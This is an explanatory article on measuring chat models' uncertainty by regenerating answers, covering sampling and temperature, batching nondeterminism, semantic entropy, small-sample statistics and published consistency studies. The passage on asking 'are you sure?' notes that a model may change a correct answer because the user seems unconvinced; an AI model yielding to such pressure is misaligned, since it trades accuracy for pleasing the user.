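# Answer instability under regeneration as a measure of uncertainty in chat models, and the effect of brevity and abstention instructions

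## What happens when a chat model answers the same question twice

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude may give two different answers to the same factual question, even when neither the model nor the question has changed. Regeneration means asking the same question again in a fresh conversation to get a new answer. Answer instability is variation in the answers' meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Two conflicting answers to a factual question usually cannot both be right, and researchers use the amount of conflict to measure the model's uncertainty.

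The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes a simple example, in which a blogger sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" 500 times. The model completed the sentence with 1,611 in 494 cases and with 1,622 in the other 6. A 2016 survey put the mountain, the highest in Queensland, Australia, at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give an older figure of 1,622 metres.

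### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the cycle in detail. The model takes in all the text so far, meaning the question, any instructions and whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

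pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called temperature. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, picks one and appends it to the text. The cycle then repeats with the longer text.

Under random sampling, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token corresponds to a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the decoder selects the token whose stretch contains the number. In the mountain example, the answer depended on the token chosen after "1" and a comma. OpenAI's API, which programmers use to send requests to a model, showed a probability of 99.3% for "611" and 0.7% for "622". A probability of 0.7% would produce three or four outdated answers in 500 attempts on average. Six is within normal chance variation, so the random draw alone is enough to explain why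 the answer changed.

An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, split the probability more evenly, with 75.3% on "611" and 23.7% on "622". The blogger attributes the split to both heights appearing in the models' training data. This is plausible, although OpenAI does not say exactly what that data contains.

Temperature controls how much of the probability goes to tokens below the top one. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores stay the same while the temperature changes:

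| Temperature | Token with score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The 500 mountain requests ran at temperature 1. If we apply the same formula to the two heights and ignore all other tokens, the outdated figure would appear about once in 20,000 answers at temperature 0.5 and about once in 13 at temperature 2. A measured rate of instability therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model.

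Some decoders also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, GPT-4o would never produce "622" in this sentence, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would still produce it about a quarter of the time.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. Software usually treats "temperature 0" as a request for greedy decoding, because using a temperature of zero in the softmax formula would mean dividing by zero. Greedy decoding makes answers more repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because it takes the most probable token even when that token is wrong.

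The choice of one token also affects everything after it. When the blogger asked in the ChatGPT product, the reply gave the height as 1,611 metres and then converted it to 5,285 feet. The model computed the conversion from text that already contained "1,611". If the decoder had drawn "622" instead of "611", the model would probably have continued with about 5,322 feet, and the reply would have looked just as coherent. A reader who sees only one reply cannot tell that the figure depended on a draw.

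### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, although in principle it should give the same text every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to numerical precision. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model computes its scores through a very large number of such additions.

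This does not explain why the order varies between two identical requests. Horace He attributes the variation to batching in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the size of the batch changes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of a graphics processor, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. He rejects this explanation, noting that the same matrix multiplication, run repeatedly on the same data, gives exactly the same result each time.

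Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a contradiction, and the 80 versions of the text should not be read as 80 different answers. When the software kept the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This fix slows generation. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it.

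Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice differed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. In the mountain example, the probabilities imply a gap of about 5 between the scores for "611" and "622". The comparison is rough because the models differ, but batching would be very unlikely to reverse a lead that large.

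Even a low rate of change per token adds up over a long reply. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed at least part of the text in 53.8% of outputs. Extra training to widen the gap between leading scores reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

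A reply's wording can change without changing its final answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the model Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, then switched to different software for the same attention calculation (the step in which a model combines information from different parts of the text). The switch changed the wording of 55.1% of replies. Accuracy was 90.2% with one and 92.6% with the other, so at least 82.8% of the problems had the right answer both times. At most about 17% of the final answers can have changed, and the true share may be a good deal lower. Repeated runs with the same software altered only 0.86% of replies, so temperature zero can be close to repeatable when the tester controls the whole set-up, which users of a hosted service do not.

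The same rounding effects occur at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they can shift the probabilities slightly before the draw. In the mountain example, the draw clearly had more influence than rounding.

Some providers have also withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a programmer sets a temperature other than the default. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the setting from the Messages methods of its Python toolkit. Someone testing Opus 4.8 has to use the default temperature, so they cannot use greedy decoding to remove the random draw from the measurement.

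### Training and reasoning

The probabilities come from training. A base model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text. GPT-2, an early example, continued the mountain sentence with "about 1,000 metres", which is grammatical but wrong.

Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant by training it further, for instance on examples of good answers to questions. This changes the model's probabilities, so the share of regenerations that give "1,622" may not match how often that figure appears in the text the base model was trained on. It can also affect how well the probabilities match the model's accuracy.

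Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced this with o1, and Anthropic keeps it always on in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If the decoder samples the reasoning tokens too, two runs may reason differently before reaching a final answer. When the blogger asked o1 about the mountain, it still sometimes gave 1,622 metres, though it mentioned that sources disagree.

Reasoning also makes instability harder to estimate from token probabilities. With GPT-4o, the probability of one token came close to predicting how often the answer would change. In a reasoning model, the chance of ending on "1,622" depends on every path the reasoning might take. The practical way to estimate it is to run the question many times and count how often that answer appears.

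### What the regenerate button adds

A programmer who uses an API can send exactly the same text twice, though the server load may differ and the provider may update the model between requests. A chat product assembles much of the input itself, so its regenerate button may not repeat the original request.

Several parts of the input can change. The product may add notes from its memory of earlier conversations, or the results of a web search. It may also include a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see and the company can revise at any time. Routing, which selects the model that handles each request, may send the second attempt to a different model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers cannot keep a web page or a stored memory from changing.

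If a chat product searches the web for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the first search might return the 2016 survey and the second an outdated government page. The answer would then change because of the search results, so the change would not be evidence of the model's own uncertainty. Regenerating answers through an API measures that uncertainty better. The regenerate button is closer to what users experience, but testing it properly requires recording the searches, memory and model version behind each reply, which an outsider usually cannot do.

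The blogger sent all 500 mountain requests through the API and did not repeat them in ChatGPT. The blogger only guessed that ChatGPT used a lower temperature, so the rate of 6 in 500 may not apply to ChatGPT's regenerate button.

### Rephrasing and challenging

Two other common checks, rephrasing the question and asking the model "are you sure?" in the same conversation, look similar to regeneration but change the input.

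*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* includes a case of the first kind, although it adds an irrelevant line instead of rewording the question. When the blogger put "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the mountain prompt, the probability of "622" rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. ChatGPT gave the height as 1,622 metres and added that this matched the bank balance. Greedy decoding would normally have returned 1,611 every time without the extra line and 1,622 every time with it.

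An answer can thus be very stable under regeneration and still depend heavily on the prompt. The effect also varies by model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct height despite the bank balance, but used the outdated figure when the blogger asked for a table of the highest point in each Australian state. If a single rephrased question produces a new answer, the wording may have shifted the probabilities, or the decoder may have sampled a different answer by chance. Telling the two apart requires regenerating each version several times.

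Asking "are you sure?" also changes the input, because the model now receives its first answer and an expression of doubt, so the second answer is not an independent draw. A model that gives 1,611 metres in almost every fresh conversation might change its answer because the user seems unconvinced, while one whose answers vary between the two heights might repeat whichever it gave first. A changed answer after a challenge can reflect the model's response to pressure as well as uncertainty about the fact, so it cannot be counted as answer instability.

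## How answer instability is defined and measured

The 500 answers about Mount Bartle Frere were easy to count because each was either 1,611 or 1,622, but most questions produce messier replies. Researchers usually measure instability in four steps: they regenerate the answer k times, extract the final answer from each reply, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute a statistic from the group sizes. Choices at each step can change the result considerably, so two careful studies of the same model may report different rates of instability.

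### Drawing samples and extracting answers

The samples should all come from the same prompt, each in a fresh conversation. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared how four models answered the same questions in different languages, drawing ten samples at each of two temperatures and varying the phrasing at random. Varying the phrasing suits a comparison of languages because the result depends less on any one phrasing. But it would probably overstate answer instability, since some of the variation comes from the phrasing.

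Extraction keeps the answer and discards the rest of the reply. A tester would keep "1,611 metres" from "Mount Bartle Frere is 1,611 metres (5,285 feet) high". Manev's extraction software also converted answers from several languages into a standard English form, so German and Spanish names for the same country would count as one answer.

Many researchers ask for short replies to make answers easier to extract. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) told the models to answer "in a single brief but complete sentence", so their main results apply to models already under a mild brevity instruction. The researchers split longer texts into individual claims and measured each one separately. Testers also need a rule for replies such as "I don't know", which they can either treat as a separate group or exclude from the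 count.

### Grouping answers that mean the same thing

The simplest method is exact matching after normalisation. Software converts the answers to lower case, removes punctuation, and may also put dates and units into a standard form, then checks whether the results are identical. This takes little compute and gives the same groups every time. It works well for single words and numbers but splits "Thomas Edison" and "Edison" into two answers, which makes the model look less stable than it is. It less often merges answers that differ in meaning, although it would treat "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state as the same answer.

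*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The question is needed because "Paris" is not a statement on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

Their procedure starts a group with the first sample, then compares each new sample with the first member of every existing group. The comparison uses DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to label pairs of statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A sample joins a group if the label is "entailment" in both directions, and starts a new group if it matches none. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets and found that the labels were right about 93% of the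 time on one and 95% on the other.

Mutual entailment can fail when answers give a date with different precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The replies agreed on the year and did not contradict each other, though the shorter ones were incomplete for someone who needed the day.

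A third option is to use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether one entailed the other. A tester can also ask the judge directly whether two answers agree for the purpose of the question, and can add an instruction about cases such as the date above. However, the judge may make mistakes or change. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini for the same task because OpenAI was retiring GPT-3.5.

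Names can cause the opposite error, where contradictory answers are grouped together. The cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes, wrongly, G12D. Exact matching separates the two answers because one letter differs. An entailment model or a judge could miss the significance of that letter and merge them.

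McCabe and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They collected 100 GPT-4o-mini answers to each of 131 questions with several possible right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then checked, for every pair of answers, whether the automatic groups matched the human ones:

| Grouping method | Questions where the answers had several meanings | Questions where all answers meant the same |
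|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge of entailment | 84% | 80% |

The right-hand column covers questions on which the model never changed its answer, so every grouping error there was a false split. Grouping with the entailment model would have given an average disagreement rate of about 11%, and grouping with the judge about 20%, when the true rate was zero. Short answers to other questions may be easier to group, but a disagreement rate of 10% means little until someone has checked the grouping by hand.

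The order of the samples can also affect the groups. Suppose a judge treats two heights as equal if they are within 5 metres of each other, and the samples are 1,611, 1,615 and 1,619. If 1,615 comes first, all three form one group. If 1,611 comes first, 1,615 matches it but 1,619 does not, so there are two groups. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can behave this way, but found that it rarely mattered in practice.

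Some researchers avoid groups and score how similar each pair of answers is. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, did this with 30 samples per question. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of different words in both. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" share three of five words and score 0.6, while "Paris" and "It's Paris" score only 0.5. Word overlap can therefore be higher for two answers that contradict each other than for two that agree. The average over many answers may still be a useful signal, but it reflects changes in wording as well as meaning.

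### Agreement, disagreement and entropy

Suppose a question has several possible answers after grouping, and answer i has probability pᵢ. Three common statistics are:

agreement rate = maxᵢ pᵢ

disagreement rate = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In practice the tester does not know each group's probability, so they estimate it as the group's share of the samples. If 7 of 10 samples fall into a group, its estimated probability is 0.7.

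The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the modal (most common) answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "consistency". The disagreement rate is the probability that two regenerations give different answers. If answer i has probability pᵢ, two regenerations both give it with probability pᵢ², so the disagreement rate is one minus the sum of these squares over all answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and increases as the probability spreads over more answers.

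If a question has three possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the agreement rate is 0.7. The squared probabilities add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the disagreement rate is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. A user who asked twice would get two different answers nearly half the time, although one answer is far more common than the others. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats using natural logarithms, or 1.16 bits using base-2 logarithms, so a report of entropy has to name the unit.

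The statistics respond differently to rare answers. For example, one question might have two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, while another has a modal answer with probability 0.7 and 30 other answers with probability 0.01 each. The agreement rate is 0.7 for both. The disagreement rate is only slightly higher for the second question (0.51 versus 0.42), but the entropy is much higher (1.63 versus 0.61 nats). Entropy therefore describes the second question better, although it is harder to estimate because a small sample will miss most of the rare answers. The disagreement rate is easier to explain because it is the probability that a user who presses the regenerate button once will get a different answer, provided that the button repeats the same request.

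Semantic entropy is the entropy computed after grouping answers that have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats and the disagreement rate from 0.58 to 0.18.

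The formula has the same form as before, but now sums over meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) = Σ_{s in c} P(s)

Here c is a group of replies with one meaning, and P(s) is the probability that the model writes the exact reply s. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the researcher can multiply them to get P(s), add up the probabilities of the sampled replies in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues also propose discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the share of samples in each group and therefore works with any chat model. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions gave almost the same result on average, so a researcher without token probabilities can use the discrete version with little loss.

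### What a small sample misses

A small sample can make a model look more stable than it is. In the worked example, the chance that five samples all give the same answer is 0.7⁵ + 0.2⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 17%. About one tester in six would therefore conclude that the answer never changes, although two regenerations differ 46% of the time.

The usual estimate of the disagreement rate is also too low on average. Putting the sample shares straight into the formula gives an average of 0.37 from five samples, instead of 0.46. The formula in effect compares each sample with every sample, including itself, so with k samples, one comparison in k is between a sample and itself and always counts as agreement. Multiplying the result by k/(k − 1), which is 1.25 for five samples, removes the error on average. Calculating the share of pairs of distinct samples that disagree, out of ten pairs for five samples,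 gives the same corrected figure.

The table shows how the uncorrected statistics change as the sample grows. The last column is for a different question, whose modal answer has a probability of 90%.

| Samples | Average disagreement estimate (true value 0.46) | Average entropy estimate (true value 0.80) | Chance that all samples agree | Chance that all samples give a 90% modal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
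| 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 54% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 3% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.79 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The k/(k − 1) correction makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Five samples from the three-answer question can only give a corrected disagreement rate of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.25 with five samples, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with 100.

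Unanimous answers in a small sample are weak evidence of stability. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 90% of the time, five samples will all match that answer 59% of the time. Five identical answers are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true probability as low as 55% for that answer. Ten identical answers raise this lower limit to 74%, and it takes about 30 to reach 90%.

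The entropy estimate has no correction as simple as k/(k − 1). It also cannot exceed ln k, because k samples can contain at most k different answers. With five samples the limit is 1.61 nats, while a question with 20 equally likely answers has a true entropy of 3.00 nats. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) uses the range from 0 to ln k to set its thresholds for high and low entropy.

### Estimating entropy from few samples

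Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species appear only once in their records, they have probably missed others. The Good-Turing method turns this idea into an estimate of coverage, here meaning the share of the total probability that belongs to answers already seen:

estimated coverage = 1 − f₁/k

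where f₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. If ten samples contain one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, the estimated coverage is 0.9. The Chao-Shen method then scales down the observed shares to make room for the missing answers and gives extra weight to answers that a sample could easily have missed.

McCabe and colleagues tested this approach on five open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They treated the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the usual formula underestimated it at typical sample sizes. They improved the correction by adding a second estimate of the number of possible answers, based on the entailment scores between samples. With ten samples from Llama-3.1-8B on a set of biomedical questions, the improved correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80. Of the three methods they compared,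 it had the lowest error for every model on all four question sets. The 100-sample reference is probably a little low too, because it has a smaller version of the same bias, so the true underestimate may be slightly larger than they report.

These corrections help on average but can make a particular estimate worse. If ten samples from the worked example split exactly 7, 2 and 1, the uncorrected entropy would be correct at 0.80, and the Chao-Shen estimate would be too high at 1.00. When all samples agree, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the Chao-Shen entropy is zero. The estimate is therefore the same for a stable question as for an unstable one that happened to give the same answer every time.

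*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian method that can give a positive estimate even when all the samples agree. The method starts with a prior over how many different answers a question is likely to have, learned from 200 other prompts, and updates it after each sample. In a simplified version with three possible answers, where every split of the probability between them is equally likely beforehand, five identical samples give an expected entropy of 0.63 nats. This is much closer to 0.80 than zero is, but it would be far too high for a question that has only one answer, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

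The full method also uses the probability of each reply. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The method requires token probabilities, which some providers do not reveal and which are hard to use with reasoning models.

### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples per question and found that using more than ten did not noticeably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Ten has since become a common choice, and Farquhar and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues used it for their main experiments. Ciosek and colleagues matched the performance of earlier semantic entropy methods with 59% as many samples. These results concern ranking questions from more to less doubtful.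 A score can rank questions well even if all its values are too low, so these results do not show that ten samples, or six, are enough to measure the disagreement rate of one question.

Two samples per question can be enough to estimate the average disagreement rate over many questions. The tester regenerates each answer once, and the fraction of questions on which the two answers differ is an unbiased estimate of that rate. With 1,000 questions, its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. Two samples provide very little information about any one question, and an entropy computed from them can only be 0 or 0.69 nats.

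Measuring a single question takes many more samples. In the mountain example, GPT-4o gave the outdated height in 6 of 500 answers, so its agreement rate was 98.8% and its disagreement rate was 2.4%. With an answer this rare, ten samples would all show the correct height 89% of the time. It would take about 250 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the outdated height at least once.

Testers can save effort by concentrating samples on doubtful questions. Ciosek and colleagues keep sampling until their estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so questions with varied answers get more samples. *Seer Self-Consistency* describes a similar rule for deciding how much reasoning to spend on a problem. The system first samples some quick answers without long reasoning. If their entropy is below a tenth of the maximum, it makes one reasoning attempt. If the entropy is higher but still below a third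 of the maximum, it makes half the full number of attempts, and otherwise it makes them all. With five quick answers, this would mean one attempt when they are unanimous, half when a single answer differs, and the full number otherwise.

Such stopping rules find obviously unstable questions with few samples, but they can end sampling too early when the first batch is unanimous. They also complicate the statistics, because the k/(k − 1) correction assumes that the tester fixed the number of samples in advance. A study that stops when the answers agree should not apply the correction unchanged.

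### How temperature and other settings change the result

More samples cannot produce a figure that holds at every setting, because the settings change the answer probabilities themselves. If each answer is a single token, the softmax formula implies that a temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities in the worked example are squared, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their total of 0.54 gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. The disagreement rate falls from 0.46 to about 0.17, although the model and the question are the same:

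| Temperature | Agreement rate | Disagreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Chance that five samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 4% |

The calculation does not work for longer answers or for models that reason before answering, so the tester has to sample at each temperature of interest.

Comparing studies by temperature alone can miss other decoding settings that affect the disagreement rate. Farquhar and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues both sampled at temperature 1, but only Farquhar and colleagues used top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and top-k sampling (k = 50). In the worked example, this top-p setting would keep the answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, which together reach 0.9, and remove the third, lowering the disagreement rate to 0.35.

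High temperatures can also make the grouping less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that at temperature 1.5, many replies were nonsensical combinations of words from the text supplied with the question, and the accuracy of the entailment labels fell to 61%. Some of the instability measured at such a temperature would come from errors in the grouping.

Studies of semantic entropy often use two temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty from ten samples at temperature 1 but checked the correctness of a separate answer drawn at 0.1. This is reasonable for finding questions that the model may get wrong, but the entropy describes how much answers vary at temperature 1. A user who receives answers at 0.1 would see them change less often.

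The definition of "inconsistent" can matter as much as the settings. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per question at temperature 0.2, and counted a question as inconsistent if the five answers were not all the same. They reported that over half of the questions in an emoji prediction task were inconsistent. Under this definition, the share of inconsistent questions rises with the number of runs, even if the model stays the same. At temperature 1, the question in the worked example would count as inconsistent 46% of the time with two runs, 83% with five and 97% with ten. At temperature 0.2 and with one-token answers, it would count as inconsistent only about 1% of the time with five runs. A figure of over half at such a low temperature therefore suggests that the leading answers were often nearly tied, though choosing an emoji is more a matter of judgement than fact.

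### What a report of instability must state

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret or compare without the details of how the researchers obtained it. A report should give:

- the model version, the date, and whether the requests went through an API or a chat product;
- the full prompt, including any system prompt and any instruction about length or uncertainty;
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning settings, or a statement that the provider does not allow changes to them;
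- the number of questions, how the researchers chose them, and the number of samples for each;
- the method for extracting and grouping answers, with its error rate on a sample checked by hand;
- the treatment of replies that give no answer;
- the formula for the statistic, including any correction for small samples and the unit of entropy;
- the margin of error, and whether the figure describes one question or an average over many.

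Publishing the raw replies is better still, because other researchers can then group them differently or compute another statistic.

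## How often answers to factual questions change

In published studies, the share of questions whose answers change when regenerated ranges from none to almost all. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, questions and settings, and the rest comes from researchers' rules for deciding whether a set of answers counts as consistent.

### Questions with two possible answers

The most widely reported test is *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University. The researchers collected 719 hypotheses, each predicting a causal relationship, from 127 articles published since 2021 in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, using the same prompt ten times, and marked an answer as right if it matched the published finding. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5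 mini in mid-2025, but did not report the temperature setting.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses answered wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

SciTechDaily confused two of these rows when it reported that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases. The 72.9% figure is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got right all ten times. Adding those on which it gave the same wrong answer all ten times raises the consistent share to 86.8%.

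GPT-5 mini gave ten identical answers for about 624 of the 719 hypotheses, whereas someone answering by coin flip would do so for only one or two (2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%). In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek describes "several cases where there were five true, five false". Coin flips would produce that even split for 25% of the hypotheses, but GPT-5 mini must have done so for fewer than 10%, since only 9.2% had between four and nine right answers.

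A fair coin is a low standard, however, because GPT-5 mini strongly favoured "true". It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported. For its overall accuracy to reach 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and right at least 76% of the time. Some of the model's stability may come from this bias rather than from knowledge of the research.

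The published shares also limit the possible disagreement rate, which is the probability that two regenerations differ. Two GPT-5 mini answers would have differed about 3% of the time if every mixed set had split nine to one, and about 7% if the splits had been as even as the published shares allow. The equivalent range for GPT-3.5 is 4% to 10%. These rates are much lower than a reader might expect from the phrase "more than a quarter of cases", although a user cannot tell in advance which hypotheses will get inconsistent answers.

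Average accuracy did not reveal most of this variation. It stayed between 78% and 81% across GPT-5 mini's ten runs because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled changes in the other direction. A tester who compared only the total scores would have concluded that the model's answers were almost perfectly repeatable.

Legal questions produced much more instability, even at temperature zero. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked each question 20 times and called it unstable if even one reply favoured a different party from the others. In tests of 2024 versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

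The researchers chose cases that had divided experienced judges, so these rates should not be applied to simple questions of fact. They also told the models to reason step by step, so small rounding differences could change the text at any point in the hundreds of tokens before the verdict. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory replies found no unsound analysis. The replies in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments.

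### Multiple-choice exams

Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to group answers, since each answer is a letter. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran open models ten times on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The prompt asked for the letter before any explanation, and the software stopped each reply after a few tokens, so the models could not reason first.

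The table shows the share of questions that passed at each temperature. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, except for Mixtral, which combines eight smaller networks.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
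| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Random guessing would pass on only about one question in 8,500, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. Pinhanez and colleagues call their standard "0.99-consistency" because a model that gives one answer 99% of the time will almost always meet it. But a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will also pass on 74% of attempts, so a pass is weaker evidence of stability than the name implies.

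In a smaller test, reported in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 30 questions from Japan's 2023 licensing exam for registered dietitians, three from each subject. They asked each question in ten separate sessions, comparing ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with three styles of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4. Neither company disclosed the temperature.

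Nagamori and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers instead of setting a pass mark. With five options, entropy ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits. The average was 0.68 for ChatGPT and, for Bing, 0.67 in the Creative style, 0.84 in Precise and 1.33 in Balanced. A question with two answers split 82 to 18 has an entropy of 0.68 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. The Balanced style was clearly the least stable, but the gap between Creative and Precise is small enough to be chance in a sample of 30 questions.

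Bing's Precise style scored highest on the exam, at 66.2%, and would have passed. But it answered only 10% of the repeated questions correctly in all ten sessions. A student using it to revise would often have seen its answer to the same question change from right to wrong between sessions.

### Models released in 2026

More recent studies have tested longer replies. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for security or privacy advice from real chatbot conversations. They sent each request ten times to five models at their default settings, which for the commercial models included reasoning and web search.

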